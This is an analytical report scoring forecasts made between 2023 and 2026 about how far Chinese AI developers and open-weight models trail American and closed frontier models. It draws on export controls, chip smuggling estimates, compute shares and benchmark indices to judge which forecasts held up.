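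Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, said in a 2023 podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". He later replied to critics that only American companies had been driving the race at that time, that others had since joined, and that he updated his views often. He compared the critics to people who blame someone for having said in 2006 that there was no recession. But his claim was about risk, which concerns what may happen, and someone who said in 2006 that there was no appreciable risk of a recession would have been wrong. The critics were nonetheless unfair to accuse him of refusing to update, because he had just said that the situation had changed.

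Schmidt named DeepSeek on national television on 15 December 2024, eleven days before V3 came out. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* also included DeepSeek's model as one of four leading Chinese ones in its test of the effects of censorship. One commenter was therefore too generous in excusing the forecasters on the ground that almost nobody had heard of DeepSeek before V3.

The post's author made the opposite error, writing in the replies that China had "obviously caught up" and was "now in the lead". China was behind on Epoch AI's index in mid-2025. The post was right that many forecasters had underestimated Chinese developers, and several of those it criticised avoided saying so, but it wrongly treated every sceptical remark about China as the same failed prediction.

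### What became of the reasons

The chip shortage was real, but it did not have the effect that Schmidt and Eva_B expected. The World Economic Forum (2025) argued that the shortage pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, for example through sparse mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at each step. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* found no strong evidence that Chinese models were more efficient than American ones. These views are compatible, because Chinese developers could have become much more efficient and still only matched American ones. Chips probably still explain part of the remaining gap. The Carnegie Endowment's *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2026) attributes the advantage that American companies had regained over the previous year partly to their having much more money and computing power.

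Censorship was the weakest of the reasons for expecting China to stay behind. Eva_B was right that nobody could make a language model reliably obey political limits, but Chinese companies did not need to. ChinaTalk described how they combined training that steers the model's answers with keyword filters outside the model. A filter can block a forbidden answer without making the model worse at mathematics, and people outside China can avoid the filter by downloading the model. The Carnegie Endowment also concluded that China had kept innovating under regulation because of how it governed the technology.

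It is much harder to say whether the Chinese state was interested in AGI. R1 doesn't show that it was, because a company can build a good reasoning model just to have a good product. garrison, who still saw no evidence of a state race after R1, thought DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI. If so, the claim that the state had no interest may have been true when people made it and become less true after an event they did not expect.

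### Scoring the statements

Most of these statements make claims about the size of the gap, who will lead, or both. The table scores the two kinds of claim separately, then gives an overall verdict.

| Statement | Distance | Who leads or competes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | "Years, not months": wrong, at most 14 months | China not "poised to surge ahead": right | Partly right |
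| Eva_B, 2023 | None given | No resources or interest to compete for AGI: depends on what counts as competing | Too vague to score |
| Leahy, 2023 | None given | "No appreciable risk" from outside the West: wrong, since others joined the race | Wrong |
| *China-AI forecasts*, 2024 | None given | No "meaningful challenge" without reform: depends on the meaning of "meaningful" | Too vague to score |
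| Tsai, April 2024 | "Possibly two years": too long, about 13 months | China behind: right | Partly right |
| Schmidt, May 2024 | "Two or three years": too long, 14 months | American lead to "continue for a while": right | Partly right |
| Tzezana, September 2024 | Half a year to a year: right | China behind: right | Right |
| Hsu's account, passed on by Gwern, 2024 | Catching up "a few years later": too slow | China a capable follower: right | Partly right |
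| Schmidt, November 2024 | None given | United States falling behind: wrong | Wrong |

The claim that Chinese developers could not come within a year of the frontier was wrong, as R1 showed within months of the last such estimates. Epoch AI's index still does not contradict the claim that they would not lead. The index can't settle the forecasts about AGI, because it ranks models that already exist, and a country that trails by half a year might still build AGI first.

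## Forecasts since 2025 that the US-China gap would narrow or widen

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, most forecasters reduced their estimates of China's lag from two or three years to months. Some expected Chinese developers to close the remaining gap, and others expected American companies to pull away as they filled larger data centres with better chips. Both sides accepted that China was short of chips, but they disagreed about how much and how soon the shortage would affect its best models.

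### The case for a small or shrinking gap

Gregory Allen wrote in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (7 March 2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the gap had narrowed significantly. He thought that even under extremely aggressive export controls, "it is unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two" for the United States.

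Allen's first reason was that the cost of any given level of ability falls very fast. He cited Epoch AI's estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year while computing resources grow 4.6-fold, for a combined gain of 13.8-fold a year. He considered it inevitable that some company would reach DeepSeek's level at DeepSeek's price, and the only surprise was that a Chinese company did so first.

His second reason was that Chinese companies kept finding ways around the controls. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a compliant chip for China. Nvidia instead blew fuses on finished A100 chips to slow their connections, left their processing power unchanged, and sold them as the A800. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December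 2022, but it did not block the A800 and the similar H800 until October 2023. DeepSeek said it used H800s to train V3, the model R1 was built on.

Every overall measurement since March 2025 has put the lag under a year, so Allen's ceiling has held. It was an easy forecast because R1 had just come out, about four months after the preview of o1. The boldest part of the forecast is untested because the controls never became extremely aggressive. Allen also expected American companies to reach AGI first, and expected the controls to have more effect once American developers had Nvidia's next generation of chips.

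Fortune changed Allen's forecast from a claim about how large the American lead could be to one about how long it would last. Lim (2025), in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*, quoted Allen correctly in the headline but opened by saying that it was unrealistic for an advantage "to last more than a few years". An American lead of six months that lasted until 2040 would fit Allen's forecast but refute Lim's version.

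*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), published two months later, on 8 May, by the security company Recorded Future, gave a shorter lag of three to six months for Chinese models, "though this time lag is shortening". The company's analysts drew on benchmarks, expert assessments and public chess-style ratings, of which Arena's are the best known. They also compared the two countries on funding, regulation, talent, adoption and compute, and found no area in which China clearly led. For example, American private investment was far larger, and China's rules slowed companies that wanted to sell to the public, though probably not frontier research.

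They therefore thought it unlikely that China would "sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030, the Chinese government's target date, but allowed that Chinese models might do better "at times or in some sectors". One did in July 2026, when Kimi K3 took first place in front-end coding on Arena.

The claim that the lag was shortening did worse. The American lead on Arena grew between February 2025 and March 2026, and the lag on Epoch AI's index has fluctuated within its earlier range. Three to six months is still a fair estimate of the lag on user votes, where the rough conversion for March 2026 gave five months, but it has usually been too short on broader tests.

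In 2026, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* made a stronger version of the narrowing argument. It put the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, and pointed out that the gap had shrunk while the United States was tightening its controls. The older figure matches the peak of Epoch AI's record in May 2024, but the newer one is much shorter than CAISI's estimate of eight months for April 2026. Part of the evidence was that four of the six most-used models that month on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, were Chinese. Usage depends on price as well as ability, however, and the article attributed the surge partly to low cost.

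The timing is also weaker evidence against the controls than it seems. Chips bought before a ban keep working after it, so the quality of a Chinese model released in 2025 could be due to chips that Nvidia sold legally in 2023. If the gap narrows while the rules tighten, the rules may be ineffective, or they may not have had time to take effect.

Astral Codex Ten described a Chinese "fast follow" strategy, in which China would accept trailing in compute, and so in models, for the ten years or so it needed to catch up in chipmaking. Smuggled chips and borrowed technology would meanwhile keep the gap to one or two years rather than four or five. If that was the plan, the gap has been smaller than China intended.

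### Amodei's two worlds

The best-known forecast that the gap would widen is in Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in late January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. Amodei had an interest in the outcome because he runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and was arguing for tighter export controls.

Amodei's argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that more computation in training gives steadily better results. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods lower the cost of reaching each level, so a company that halves the cost gets the 40% model for $5 million. Amodei guessed that such gains were cutting costs by a factor of about four each year. He expected companies to spend the savings on smarter models, so better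 methods would not reduce demand for chips.

By this reasoning, DeepSeek's low costs were normal. Amodei judged V3 close in performance to American models "7-10 months older" and about twofold worse on the scaling curve than the best American models. He reasoned that costs fall fourfold in a year and that V3's lower quality should halve them again, so a model like V3 should cost about an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier. His estimate of the lag has held up, as Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at seven months.

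Amodei explained R1 differently. He said developers had only just begun to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to teach models to reason at length. Spending on this stage was still so low that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. He predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as the leaders' spending rose to hundreds of millions and then billions.

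That forecast was unconditional, and it looks wrong. In June 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a six-month-old OpenAI model, and at least three Chinese companies were releasing strong reasoning models. They were all still behind, but that alone doesn't support his forecast, because they had also been behind in January 2025.

Amodei made a more accurate forecast in a footnote. He thought that DeepSeek's reported stock of 50,000 Nvidia chips was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, and expected that gap "to grow greatly" with the next generation of data centres. Epoch AI's comparison of Anthropic's spending on compute with that of MiniMax and Zhipu AI supports this forecast, although it doesn't cover DeepSeek. The gap in chips seems to have grown a lot, even though the gap in models did not.

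Amodei's main forecast depended on whether China could get millions of chips. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require that many, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would certainly have them. If China did too, there would be "a bipolar world", with powerful models in both countries. If it didn't, "we'll (at least temporarily) live in a unipolar world", and the leaders might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using their AI to build better AI. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

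Anthropic later made a similar argument through two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects "transformative" AI to exist. It called the controls "incredibly successful" and said that Chinese developers had stayed close only through talent, loopholes and large-scale distillation of American models. In his essay, Amodei had expressly taken no position on distillation. If distillation is a large part of why the gap is small, blocking it should widen the gap even if China's chip supply stays the same, so the newer argument can be tested in a way the older one could not.

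### Why a chip shortage might show late

Lennart Heim explained most fully how the gap in chips could grow while the gap in models stayed small. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which ChinaTalk first published on 29 April, opens with his forecast that "China will likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year". He argued that this would matter less than people thought, because the American advantage lay in total compute.

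Besides training its best model, a developer needs chips to test ideas, produce training data and run models for customers. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated that OpenAI used only about 40% of its compute in 2024 on training runs, and 33% on serving users. Heim compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with one production line can still build a flagship product, but it can't build many of them, sell them cheaply or try out ten new designs at once.

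A country can be very short of chips and still have enough for one training run the size of DeepSeek V3's. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. The consultancy SemiAnalysis attributes 50,000 chips to DeepSeek and its parent company, and that many chips could do that in about 56 hours. The chip count is unconfirmed, the chips differ in speed, and DeepSeek's figure leaves out all the experiments that came before the run.

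A follower also needs less compute than the leader did, because methods improve and spread. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pointed out in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* that companies learn from rivals' papers, from talking to their models and from hiring their staff. A simple calculation shows what this does to the lag. Suppose that new methods reach both countries at once, and that the follower's training runs always use 1/*k* of the leader's compute. If better methods and larger budgets together multiply the effective size of a training run by *g* each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

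12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months.

The middle column below uses the growth rates Allen cited, with *g* at 13.8. The last column assumes that training budgets stop growing in both countries and only methods improve, so *g* is 3.

| Leader's advantage in training compute (*k*) | Lag if budgets keep growing | Lag if budgets stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.2 months | 7.6 months |
| 5 times | 7.4 months | 17.6 months |
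| 10 times | 10.5 months | 25.2 months |
| 25 times | 14.7 months | 35.2 months |

A fivefold disadvantage in compute gives a lag close to the measured average. This may be a coincidence, since nobody outside the companies knows the real ratio and methods take time to spread. If the disadvantage stays constant, so does the lag. To double the lag, the leader has to square its advantage, for example from five times to 25. The lag also grows if progress slows everywhere, because the follower then waits longer for better methods and bigger budgets to make up the difference.

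According to Heim, a compute shortage should affect deployment first. He described AI systems as virtual employees and wrote that the United States, with "roughly 10 times more compute capacity", could deploy ten times as many as China. But his own chart shows the United States with 77% of the total and China with 12%, a ratio of only about 6.5 to 1. The effect of running fewer experiments should appear later. A company that can test fewer ideas this year finds fewer improvements, which makes its next generation of models worse.

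The effect on China's best single model should come last, when one training run needs a large part of the country's chips. Heim estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s. The Huawei cluster would use more energy and be much harder to coordinate. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Huawei's chips were spread among many developers and often defective, which made large training runs "much more difficult, though not impossible".

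Stockpiles could delay all these effects. Heim wrote that a proxy company had obtained about three million chip dies for Huawei from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, with computing power equal to about a million Nvidia H100s, and that Chinese companies had bought enough high-bandwidth memory for the next few years.

Some evidence suggests that deployment was suffering. In May 2025 Wang Qi, then a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, called the shortage of chips the "most severe problem", according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He expected tighter controls to widen the gap in the short term, which CSIS took to mean the gap in adoption. The small number of Chinese models near the top of LiveBench is also what Heim would expect.

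The OpenRouter figures count against one part of the argument, Heim's view that a shortage of compute would limit China's ability to provide AI services abroad. An American hosting company can supply the compute for an open-weight Chinese model, so Chinese models can become popular without Chinese data centres, though some of the revenue then goes to the host.

Heim's forecast for 2025 was wrong on overall ability. In November CAISI still judged the best Chinese model behind the leading American ones, and at the end of the year Chinese models trailed by about eight months on Epoch AI's index. Heim had said "likely", which allows for some chance of being wrong. If he meant 70%, his Brier score is 0.49, about twice as bad as always saying 50%. Later in the article he wrote only that China "may achieve competitive individual AI models this year", which was right.

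His longer-term forecast was that controls "may eventually bite harder" if training runs keep growing. He gave no date, so the forecast can't be proven wrong. If Chinese models stay close in a given year, the shortage may not have affected them yet, or it may never affect them.

### AI 2027's forecast for China

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the story, by mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, its own chips are about three years behind, and DeepCent is "about six months behind the best OpenBrain models". China's leader then begins to nationalise AI research. Over the following year, China brings its best researchers into one group and builds a very large datacentre beside a nuclear power station.

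*Why America Wins*, the group's defence of the scenario, forecasts neither a widening nor a narrowing gap. It states that "China lags the US by 3-6 months through 2028". The group estimated that the United States had 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%, and it expected these shares to change little through 2027.

It compared single projects to explain why a country with a fifth of the compute would stay so close. American chips were spread across many companies. Google had the most, with about 15% of the world's advanced compute, and OpenAI had 5% to 10%. China's DeepSeek had barely 1%. The group expected China to gather 10% of the world's compute into one national effort, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company. The summary of AI 2027 describes this effort as millions of chips in one zone, with about as much compute as a single top American lab. If the size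 of training runs were proportional to total compute, the formula above would put China more than ten months behind before such a merger and two to three months behind after it.

Many readers objected that the group had ignored Chinese talent. It replied that compute limits how fast researchers can test ideas. In its model, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, would speed up progress only 25-fold, so a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent "barely even registers". But if the effect of extra researchers followed a constant power law, those figures would imply that four times the talent gives about 1.9 times the speed. The real figure should be lower, because part of the 25-fold gain comes from the quality of the added researchers, but it need not be negligible.

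The estimate of six months for mid-2026 was right. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind in June, and scaling01's provisional figure for K3 in July was four to five months. The wider range of three to six months has not always held, because the lag was about eight months in December 2025 and, by CAISI's estimate, again in April 2026. A no-change forecast of seven months would have been about as accurate.

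The 12% share is harder to check. Dean, who wrote the scenario's compute forecast, measured compute in H100-equivalents (one unit is the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's work but measures compute by electrical power. One of its notes puts China's share at 11.5% by power and only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. The 12% figure therefore looks much too high by Dean's measure.

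Other counts are less conclusive. Epoch AI's estimates, which include smuggled chips, imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 10% of the 18 million that Dean projected for the whole world. Dean also counted part of the compute that Chinese companies use abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. Including it would raise the share. A firm verdict would require a count of the chips that Chinese companies owned or rented in mid-2026 and a world total made by the same method. Epoch AI's database of chip imports is a likely source for such a count. Its *Geopolitics of AI* lists the database as updated in November 2026.

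The national merger appears not to have begun on time, since Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek each released a competing model between July and September 2026. Separate releases in the first months do not rule out that it has begun, because a state could start such a project in secret and the companies in the scenario take a year to merge.

The AI Futures Project could also say that its scenario's dates were too early. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the forecast pace. At that pace, the events the scenario places in mid-2026 should happen around March 2027. If the Chinese companies are still separate at the end of 2027 and still within six months of the frontier, the group will have been wrong about why China would keep up, even if it was right about how far behind China would be.

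### Whether the conditions were met

Amodei's unipolar world and Allen's hopes for the controls both depended on stopping large-scale smuggling, but it continued. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate was 660,000, roughly a third of China's compute. Indictments and investigative reporting alone pointed to nearly 300,000.

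Amodei had argued that smuggling on this scale was unlikely, since $1 billion of trade can be hidden but "it's hard to hide $100B or even $10B". He put the cost of 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, and at that price, $20,000 each, Epoch AI's median estimate comes to about $13 billion. The true sum may be smaller because newer chips cost less for the same processing power, but either he misjudged how much smugglers could hide or the authorities missed a large amount of trade that wasn't well hidden.

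It is less clear whether China now has the "millions of chips" in Amodei's forecast. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, which smuggling controls don't affect. China as a whole therefore meets, or nearly meets, the condition for a bipolar world. But Amodei expected several American companies to have millions of chips each, and nothing in these estimates suggests that any one Chinese developer does. If the condition applies to individual companies, China has not met it.

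AI 2027 assumed poor enforcement and continued smuggling through 2027. Those assumptions have held so far, so its forecast for China can be scored as it stands. The group also forecast that strict enforcement would give America a strong lead in 2027 and keep it until 2035 or beyond. Nobody can check this forecast, or Amodei's of a unipolar world, while enforcement remains weak. The Asia Society's claim that denying China compute cannot preserve a lead is also untested, because the United States has never fully denied China compute.

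If stricter enforcement had cut China's compute by a third, and Chinese developers had shrunk their training runs in proportion, the American advantage would have grown by half. By a rough estimate from the formula, that would have added a little under two months to China's lag at the recent pace of progress. By Heim's argument, the effect on the best models would have been even smaller at first, because Chinese companies would have protected their most important runs and cut deployment and experiments instead.

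### Verdicts and open questions

By the end of 2027 it should be possible to test the argument that China's compute shortage will hold back its best models after a delay. Dean projected that the leading American company would have 40 times as much compute by then as at the end of 2024, while China's share of the world total stayed the same. If Chinese models still trail by eight months or less on Epoch AI's index, the predicted effect will not have appeared in the period when the argument's supporters expected it to matter most. A lag above 14 months, the previous maximum, would strongly support the argument. Testing the claim about deployment requires other evidence, such as how much of the world's AI use runs on Chinese-owned chips.

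Amodei's conditional forecast may never be tested cleanly. If no AI smarter than almost all humans exists by the end of 2027, his timing will have been wrong and the rest of the forecast will remain unresolved. If one does exist, the test will be whether a Chinese developer has a comparable system within months.

| Forecast | Yardstick | Horizon | Verdict at December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025: strong reasoning models soon beyond most companies' reach | Number of companies near the frontier | "Rapidly" | Wrong |
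| Amodei: gap in cluster size to grow greatly | Chips per developer | Next generation of clusters | Probably right |
| Amodei: bipolar world if China gets millions of chips, unipolar if not | Who has AI smarter than almost all humans | 2026–27 | Not yet decided |
| Allen (CSIS), March 2025: lead of no more than a year or two | None named; scored on lag in months | None | Right so far |
| Allen: American companies likely first to AGI | First company to build it | None | Not yet decided |
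| AI 2027, April 2025: China six months behind | Lag behind the best American models | Mid-2026 | Right |
| AI 2027: China has 12% of AI compute | H100-equivalents | Mid-2026 | Probably too high; needs a matching world count |
| AI 2027: China begins to nationalise AI research | Merger of companies and chips | Mid-2026 | Apparently wrong on timing |
| *Why America Wins*: lag of three to six months | Lag in months | Through 2028 | Not yet decided, but outside the range at times |
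| Heim, April 2025: China likely to match American models | Model capabilities, on benchmarks | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Heim: controls may bite harder later | Training, experiments and deployment | None | Too vague to score without a date |
| Recorded Future, May 2025: lag of three to six months and shortening | Chess-style ratings, benchmarks and expert views | None | Partly right: the size was fair on user votes, but the lag did not keep shrinking |
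| Recorded Future: Chinese models ahead at times or in some sectors | Model performance | Before 2030 | Right |
| Recorded Future: no lasting Chinese lead | Overall AI leadership | 2030 | Not yet decided |

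## Forecasts about open models catching up with closed ones

The argument over whether open models can match closed ones began when the best open models were American, not Chinese. Some forecasters expected open models to overtake those of Google and OpenAI, while others expected open developers to fall far behind because of secrecy and cost.

### The Google memo

Fortune (2023) reported that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a memo inside the company in April 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May in *Google “We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI”* and added that they did not agree with it. Sernau wrote that "we aren't positioned to win this arms race and neither is OpenAI". He forecast that "open source alternatives can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI "unless they change their stance."

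Sernau was writing weeks after Meta's LLaMA model had leaked. Volunteers had already run it on a laptop and tuned it to follow instructions. Much of his argument relied on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that made such tuning cheap. LoRA leaves a model's large tables of parameters unchanged and learns a correction to each, written as the product of two much thinner tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, a full correction requires learning 16.8 million numbers, while two tables of width eight require 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Sernau estimated that such an update cost about $100. He argued that updates from many contributors would add up, so quick work on small models would beat slow work on giant ones.

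His evidence that this was already happening came mostly from tests of chat. In one, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of Open Assistant, a free model, by only 51.7% to 48.3%, a gap of about 12 points on Arena's scale. He concluded that the best small models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT".

In July 2023, open models had not caught up with closed ones, except in casual conversation. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released that month, scores 113 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-4, then four months old, scores 126. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran open and closed models on four benchmarks from the period, covering school mathematics, short programs, trivia and multiple-choice questions. On a composite where 100 is the period's best result, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2-70B scored 39.9. Open models did not close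 that gap until July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

How open models closed the gap also counts against the memo. Llama 3.1 405B was a giant model trained from scratch, which Sernau had called the hard path. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice as many as it estimates for GPT-4. Cheap tuning made open models more useful, but the large advances came from companies that could afford a large training run and chose to give away the resulting model.

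Sernau was more accurate about small models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less, according to its summary in *Open-weight models*. He was also right that companies would struggle to keep their methods secret.

He expected that customers would not pay for a restricted model once free ones were comparable in quality. It is debatable whether free models are now comparable, but customers do pay for restricted ones. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. The open model Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own composite of agent benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it.

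### Zuckerberg's forecast for Llama

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a bolder forecast in an open letter in July 2024. "Starting next year", he wrote, "we expect future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry" (quoted in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*, 2025). He also wrote that Meta could afford to give its models away because its business, unlike those of OpenAI and Anthropic, did not depend on selling access to them.

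The forecast was reasonable when he made it. At its release, Llama 3.1 405B ranked third among the 67 models that Epoch AI then tracked, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*. It scored 128 on the ECI, against 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI treats that difference as a tie, so an open model was level with the frontier for seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September.

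Meta's next generation failed by this standard. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Llama 4 Maverick, released on 5 April 2025, scores 133.5, while OpenAI's o3, released 11 days later, scores 144.2. Llama 4 was not the best open model either, because an updated DeepSeek V3, released 12 days before it, scores 136.2.

In mid-2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, under a new name and kept the weights closed. It cited safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Epoch AI gives Muse Spark a score of 155.1, lower than the 157.7 it gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which was released a month earlier.

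Meta still releases some open models. Axios' *Meta to open source versions of its next AI models* (2026) reported in April that Meta planned open versions of its new models and knew they might not compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's in every area. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics card (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). It also promised to release the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The forecast that Llama would lead the industry from 2025 was still wrong.

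### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a widening gap

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted instead that open models would fall further behind. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he granted that they were "pretty good" but thought "this will likely change fairly dramatically in the next couple years". The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes the passage.

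Aschenbrenner's (2024) main reason was that nearly all progress in frontier algorithms now happened inside the leading companies. If they kept their methods secret, outsiders would have to rediscover each one. Cost was another reason. He expected trillions of dollars to go into chips, data centres and power before the end of the decade, and few developers who give their models away could spend on that scale.

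His two years ended in mid-2026, and whether his forecast held depends on how the gap is measured. It shrank in months but grew in points on Epoch AI's index. In May 2024, weeks before the essay, DeepSeek-V2 became the first open model to match GPT-4 on the index, 14 months after GPT-4's release. In the first five months of 2026, the lag averaged four months, or six by a stricter rule. Alibaba's open Qwen2-72B was about three points behind GPT-4o when the essay came out, and the average gap was eight points in early 2026, when the frontier was moving much faster.

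Neither result is the dramatic change he described. An open model half a year behind can still do most of the tasks for which people bought closed models half a year earlier.

Secrecy worked less well than Aschenbrenner expected. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1, but DeepSeek-R1 came out only about four months after the o1 preview. Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which one company makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. Distillation speeds this up. In his defense, Aschenbrenner's forecast assumed the secrets would stay secret, and he warned in the same essay that the leading companies treated security "as an afterthought".

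### Why a year became three months

Epoch AI has published three estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open model matched closed ones "with a lag of about one year". In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at about three months. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months. The three figures come from different methods, so they don't establish that the lag fell sharply and then began to grow.

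The 2024 report compared models on technical benchmarks and training compute. By its count, Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The 2025 estimate uses the ECI, which did not exist in 2024, and counts a statistical tie as catching up. On that scale, the same Llama model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been released only a month earlier. The lag for this one release is therefore either 16 months or one month, depending on which closed model it is taken to match.

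The estimates also cover different periods. The later one covers most of 2025, when DeepSeek and other Chinese developers were releasing strong models every few months.

Epoch AI's averaging also shortens the lag. It measured the delay at each level of the index that an open model had already reached, then took the mean. In October 2025 no open model with a score was near GPT-5, so the mean excluded the still-growing delay in matching it. The unrounded result was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3.

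For 2026, Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over every day of the period, which counts delays that had not yet ended. The two figures are poor evidence that open models fell further behind, because the method changed and the 2026 estimate of four months is well within the earlier interval. Epoch AI nonetheless calls the 2026 gap "slightly larger".

### Other measurements

Several other measurements do suggest that open models have fallen further behind closed ones since the gap was at its smallest. Stanford HAI put the best closed model's lead on Arena at 0.5% in August 2024 and about 3.3% in March 2026. At the later date, voters would have preferred the closed model about 57% of the time. However, August 2024 was an unusually good time for open models, because Llama 3.1 405B had just come out and o1 had not.

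*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, finds across 17 benchmarks that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. By its estimate, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The difference between public and private benchmarks fits what CAISI found for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert wrote that he presumed the leading Chinese developers focused slightly more on benchmarks than American ones did, because they want to appear close behind. He thought it naive to explain their results by that alone.

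Cloutier and colleagues conclude instead that open models are catching up faster. They divide the record into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

Three eras are weak evidence for a trend, and the result depends on the starting model. If the agent era begins with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, the catch-up time is six months and has not halved. They also measure how long open models take to match a fixed target, while the best closed models keep improving. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, it was still six points behind GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch AI's index.

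The lag is even shorter on the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares each leading open model with the earliest closed model that has the same score. The gap falls from nearly 10 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for V4 Pro, though CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, from the software company Doubleword, used data from Artificial Analysis to forecast an exact date for parity. Its own results were a poor basis for that forecast, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks was just under five months and stayed almost flat for the whole period. In November 2026, the best Chinese model was still well behind on Artificial Analysis's index.

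Open models tend to lag further behind on particular skills. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 was the best open model. It also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Period | Source | Measure | Open models' gap |
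|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Epoch AI, reported by TIME | Technical benchmarks | About a year |
| August 2024 | Stanford HAI | Arena | 0.5% |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over score levels | 3.5 months, 7 points |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over days | 4 months (6 if strict), 8 points |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Arena | 49 points, about 3.3% |
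| Spring 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private |
| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

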